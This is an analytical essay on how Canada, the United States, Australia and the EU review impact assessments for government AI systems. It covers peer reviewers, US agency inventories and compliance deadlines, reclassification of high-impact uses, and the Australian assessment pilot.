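The official who completes an impact assessment often wants the project to go ahead. If that official writes that the benefits agency's fraud detector is "highly accurate", someone else needs to know enough to ask about the 980 honest claims it wrongly flags each year, and have enough authority for the question to matter. All the main government tools provide for a checker, but checkers differ in what they see and whether they can stop the system.

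| Checker | What the checker sees | Power to stop the system | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: peer reviewer, from Level II up | The questionnaire, test results, privacy and security documents, and the model where possible | None; a senior official decides | The report or a plain-language summary, before launch |
| United States: independent reviewer inside the agency | The impact assessment, and whatever else the agency provides | None of the reviewer's own | Usually an inventory entry on whether a review took place |
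| United States: official who accepts the risk | The assessment with the reviewer's comments | Can refuse to sign | The same |
| Australia: approving officer | The assessment and the analysis behind it | Can refuse to endorse the use | Nothing required |
| EU: notified body, an organisation that a government authorises to certify products | The developer's technical documentation, with access to data for tests | Can refuse the certificate | Certificate details, for some systems |
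| EU: market surveillance authority | Documentation and data on request; source code in limited cases | Can order a correction or withdrawal | No routine report |

### Reviewers who advise and officials who decide

Canada has the most developed form of review. Under the Government of Canada's guide, reviewers can come from another public body, a university, a civil society group or a private firm, and normally need five years of relevant experience. A Level IV system needs at least two reviewers, who write separate reports. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns that two departments reviewing each other's work could look biased.

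The reviewer starts by checking the questionnaire against the evidence. If a department left out points because it did not know where the training data came from, and the supplier has since provided that information, the reviewer can ask for a corrected form and wait for it before continuing. The correction could move the system to a level with stricter safeguards.

The reviewer's other findings are only advice. The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. An assistant deputy minister considers both the report and the response. The guide only encourages the department to publish its response, so a claimant could read a serious objection without learning whether anyone acted on it. Reviewers do not have to rerun the tests, so they could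 miss a mistake in the supplier's calculations.

American reviewers are closer to the project. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) compares the rules under Biden and Trump. The Biden memorandum assigned the review to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, while Trump's M-25-21 allows anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system to do it. The wider choice makes it easier to find a reviewer who understands the technology, but that reviewer may work for the same manager who wants the system in use soon.

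The official who signs for the risk is in a stronger position, because the impact assessment is incomplete without the signature, and an agency without a complete assessment does not meet the minimum practices. The signature also identifies someone an inspector or a congressional committee can question later.

In Australia, the approving officer checks whether the analysis supports the assessing officer's recommendation and whether the use needs a full assessment. An agency must tell the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which is in charge of the policy, about any use with a high inherent risk, but only after deciding to deploy it. Agencies also send the DTA their internal registers of AI uses every six months, according to the APS Academy. The DTA therefore usually learns about a use too late to object to it.

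New South Wales, by contrast, has an AI Review Committee that examines systems agencies rate as high or critical risk, in addition to the agency's own assessment, Apolitical reports. That seems better for a fraud detector that can interrupt rent support, though it still relies on the agency to rate the risk correctly.

### Why most EU developers check their own systems

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a developer has to establish that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out who does the checking:

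- For most listed uses, including benefits, employment, education and credit, the developer does it alone. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity.
- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the developer can do the same only if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For AI in regulated products, the developer follows the procedure that already applies to the product. For many medical devices, that involves a notified body.

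The Act's recitals attribute the first rule to certifiers' limited experience. Notified bodies know how to test a lift or a pacemaker, but few had judged whether a model sorts benefit claimants fairly. Requiring their approval for every system could have caused long queues and produced certificates of doubtful value. The recitals present the arrangement as suitable for an initial phase, and the Act as adopted lets the Commission extend outside certification to more of the listed uses.

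The explanation is reasonable, but it means nobody outside the company has to read the fraud detector's test report before the company sells the detector. A market surveillance authority can demand the report later and order the system off the market, but it first needs a reason to look, such as a complaint, a serious incident or a deployer's warning.

Interviews for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) give some idea of how well developers might do on their own. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers conducted 38 interviews with developers, deployers and experts about systems used in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits.

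None of the developers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many relied on human oversight to control the risks. In some cases, people talking about the same system disagreed on whether it was high-risk.

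The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the duties applied or official guidance existed. They describe companies' starting points, so they cannot show that the Act has failed. Several interviewees expected the Act to help them build better systems. Still, a developer will not test for a risk it has not thought of, and for most listed uses Article 43 does not require anyone else to check for missed risks before the system is sold.

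The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Article 77 of the Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation they need for their work and, in certain situations, ask for technical tests of a system. An equality body could use these powers to examine whether the fraud detector flags refugees more often. However, some data protection authorities already struggled to find resources for their existing work, and the Act gives them more to do.

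### The American deadline of April 2026

The first large test of compliance is in the United States. In their 2025 inventories, 41 federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classified 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to those uses or stop them.

The inventories looked bad before the deadline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of the government's data file, covers all 445 uses, including those that agencies had not yet deployed:

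| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

A blank does not prove that the agency did nothing, and most of the blanks probably came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 215 of the 445 uses and added the sections on these safeguards to its inventory only around the deadline. If all 215 were blank in the original file, the other agencies left about 103 of their 230 uses without an answer on independent review, or 45%, compared with 71% for all agencies. That is still a poor record, because agencies had known about the rules for a year.

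The reporters behind FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The answers and updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
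| Labor | Reported full compliance, having paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
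| Energy | Reclassified two Copilot tools at a national laboratory |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

These are the agencies' own accounts, and NASA's shows why someone should check a spokesperson's statement against the records. The silence from the departments of Justice and Homeland Security matters most, because together they had 169 high-impact uses, many of them in law enforcement.

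### Reclassification and waivers

An agency that cannot meet the requirements for a high-impact use can reclassify the use as not high-impact. Reclassifying is sometimes right. The Energy Department's change is easy to defend because a general office assistant like Copilot seldom provides the main basis for a decision about anyone.

Other changes are harder to judge. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies also accepted 445 uses as high-impact and listed 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

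A dispute at the Small Business Administration closely resembles the benefits example. The agency had reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of the managers running the projects, found a pilot missing from the agency's inventory. The pilot was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the inspector general that it was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

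The inspector general's reading seems right, since M-25-21 lists fraud detection in public benefits and services among the presumed high-impact uses. The case also shows a gap in the memorandum's own checks. An independent reviewer comments on a written assessment, so the reviewer has nothing to read if managers decide that no assessment is necessary. An inspector general can still look for systems that nobody listed.

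Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had waived the independent review, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so apparently did not need a waiver. Langevin reports that the Labor Department and a small justice agency expected to grant none. Agencies may find the requirements manageable, or they may find it easier to reclassify a use than to waive the requirements, because a waiver must be certified again every year.

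### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards for its 50-plus high-impact uses. The memorandum required agencies to discontinue uses that did not comply by April, so it is unclear on what basis the department kept some of them running between April and July.

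Several entries had changed in ways that reduced the information available:

- The border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". The tool had been in operation since September 2025.
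- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

The department also made some improvements, such as giving a written reason for downgrading a visa database and upgrading a screening tool at the airport security agency to high-impact. But the tool's entry lists an appeal process as "not applicable", although a mistake could stop someone from travelling.

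The licence plate tool is the most worrying of these entries. The exemption for pilots covers only limited trials, and the tool's ten months of operation seem too long to qualify. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged in October, in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, that the department and ICE still fell short of the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

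### What the Australian pilot changed

Australia tested its form before making assessments compulsory. In a voluntary trial from September to November 2024, 21 agencies used a draft and reported 43 assessments. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, 22 ended at the first stage because the risks were low, 14 went further, and the agencies did not specify the type for the other seven. Only two of the 43 uses had a high-risk rating.

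None of the 14 longer assessments was completed, because none got through legal review. Only a handful went through the formal internal governance review. Lawyers wanted to know exactly what they were signing off, and they usually needed at least several weeks. Some delay was to be expected, since the pilot was optional and lasted three months. The pilot therefore provided almost no evidence about the checks that matter most for a risky system.

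The survey results are more encouraging. Agencies submitted 23 responses after their assessments, and the percentages for the yes-or-no questions fit 22 answers:

| Question | Yes | No | Not applicable or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the form help to identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Did an approving official ask for more information first? | 11 | 5 | 6 |
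| Did the assessment lead to any change in the project? | 9 | 11 | 2 |

Half of the respondents had an approving official who asked for more before agreeing, so those officials probably did more than add a signature. Nine of the 22 projects changed, which is a respectable number given that most of the uses were simple and low-risk. But the survey did not measure how large the changes were, so a new sentence in a privacy notice would count as much as a redesigned model. Even if these 22 had been a random sample of government projects, the true share of projects that changed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

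Officers had the most trouble rating the risks. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging section. The draft told officers to rate each risk after allowing for the safeguards they planned, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards at once. An optimistic officer could write "staff will check every flag" and rate the fraud detector as low risk, which would end the assessment. Participants also admitted that officers "don't know what they don't know", and the agency acknowledges that some low ratings may have been wrong for that reason.

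The final version partly fixes this problem. Officers now rate the inherent risk first and the residual risk at the end, which makes it harder to leave the process early on the basis of a promise.

The change to legal review is less clearly an improvement. On the final form, officers identify the relevant laws and state whether the agency has sought legal advice. Teams will finish more assessments this way, but a lawyer can no longer withhold approval. For a system that affects benefits, an approving officer should probably insist on seeing the advice.

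Because the pilot produced only two high-risk assessments, the Digital Transformation Agency found no strong evidence for a central body to examine such cases, though it may reconsider if their number grows. That reasoning is a little circular, because the agencies that rated the risks were the ones a central body would check.

### Whether assessments change decisions

Critics of self-assessment argue that officials have already decided to use a system when they describe it, and complete the assessment as a formality. In their account, a reviewer gives advice and a manager signs the assessment, but the people affected notice no difference. Much of the evidence above fits this criticism, particularly the deleted safeguards and the interviews in which nobody had assessed rights systematically.

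Several systems changed or disappeared after an assessment, although the link to the assessment is stronger in some cases than in others. If the criticism is right, assessments should seldom lead to such changes.

| Case | What happened | Evidence that the assessment rules caused it |
|---|---|---|
| US Labor Department | Paused or discontinued uses | Good: the department said they had not met the standards, but did not name them |
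| US Veterans Affairs | Moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | Fair: it happened around the deadline and removed the duty to comply |
| US State Department | Retired a high-impact use that had been in a pilot | Weak: the timing fits, but there is no stated reason |
| ICE's Hurricane Score, which predicted whether immigrants would abscond | Retired after about seven years | Weak: no official reason |
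| ICE's CV screening tool | Retired within months of its launch | Weak: no official reason, and its hiring was already under scrutiny |
| Australian pilot | Respondents reported changes to nine projects | Good on the cause, but the size of the changes is unknown |

Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the Hurricane Score had probably not helped ICE in the way it intended. If so, ICE might have dropped the tool even without an inventory. An agency can also relabel a system as a "pilot" without changing how staff use it, which may be what happened with the licence plate entry.

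Assessments can therefore change decisions, but they are most likely to do so when leaving one incomplete has a consequence. Labor and Veterans Affairs acted when they faced a deadline to comply or stop. At Homeland Security, where the consequence was doubtful, the form could stay unfinished for months while the systems ran.

### Records that outsiders can use

Defenders of the forms can point out that even if an assessment changes nothing before launch, it creates a record that someone outside the department can use later.

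Canadian immigration lawyers have done this. Kaye found that almost half of the 22 assessments published by August 2024 came from the immigration department. The assessments were the main public source of information that William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia, had about systems that help to decide his clients' cases. One assessment covered a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. The department published it with an analysis of the tool's effects on people by gender and age. Lawyers had previously requested such analyses with little success.

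Tao and his colleagues learned from that document that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants. A lawyer can now ask whether a client's travel history put the application in a slower queue, which hardly anyone would have thought to do before. Kaye's account gives no example of a lawyer overturning a decision this way, so the benefit so far is better knowledge.

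Benoit Deshaies, who helps to run the Canadian process at the Treasury Board, told Kaye that the assessments varied in quality but had improved over five years. IT departments often wrote the early ones alone, while later teams also included lawyers and subject specialists. Departments do not have to consult his team, though he thought that those who did produced more robust assessments. Deshaies is judging his own programme, but the broader teams could plausibly explain the improvement, because a software engineer may not recognise a problem of procedural fairness.

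American inventories have been useful in a similar way. Outsiders could tell that the border agency had deleted its safeguards because the January version still showed them. Because there was an inventory to check, the inspector general could point out that the loan fraud pilot was missing from it. This safeguard depends on publication, so it offers little protection with the Australian form, which agencies don't have to publish.

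Critics and defenders are partly looking at different periods, with critics focused on decisions before launch and defenders on what people can do afterwards. Better data could settle much of the disagreement about the period before launch.

Canada already collects some of that data. Departments complete the questionnaire twice but only have to publish the second one. Publishing both would let researchers see whether the system and its safeguards changed in between. Peer review begins at Level II, so researchers could also compare systems that scored just above the Level II threshold with those just below it. If review matters, the systems above the threshold should change more. A few dozen assessments would be too few for a firm answer, but the comparison would become more reliable as more were published.

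Australia could test whether outside reviewers lead projects to make changes. The Digital Transformation Agency could assign a reviewer to a random half of medium-risk projects. Someone who did not know which projects had a reviewer would then record whether each one changed its model, safeguards or launch decision. If 20% of projects changed without a reviewer and 50% with one, about 39 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

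A team can add a safeguard that does not work, so changes before launch would not prove that anyone was safer. Researchers running the same experiment should therefore follow the systems for a year and compare wrong decisions, complaints and successful appeals. If projects with outside reviewers changed more but treated people no better, critics would have a strong case that the review had only improved the paperwork. To test the defence, researchers would need to trace how often lawyers, journalists and inspectors used a published assessment, and whether a department corrected anything as a result.
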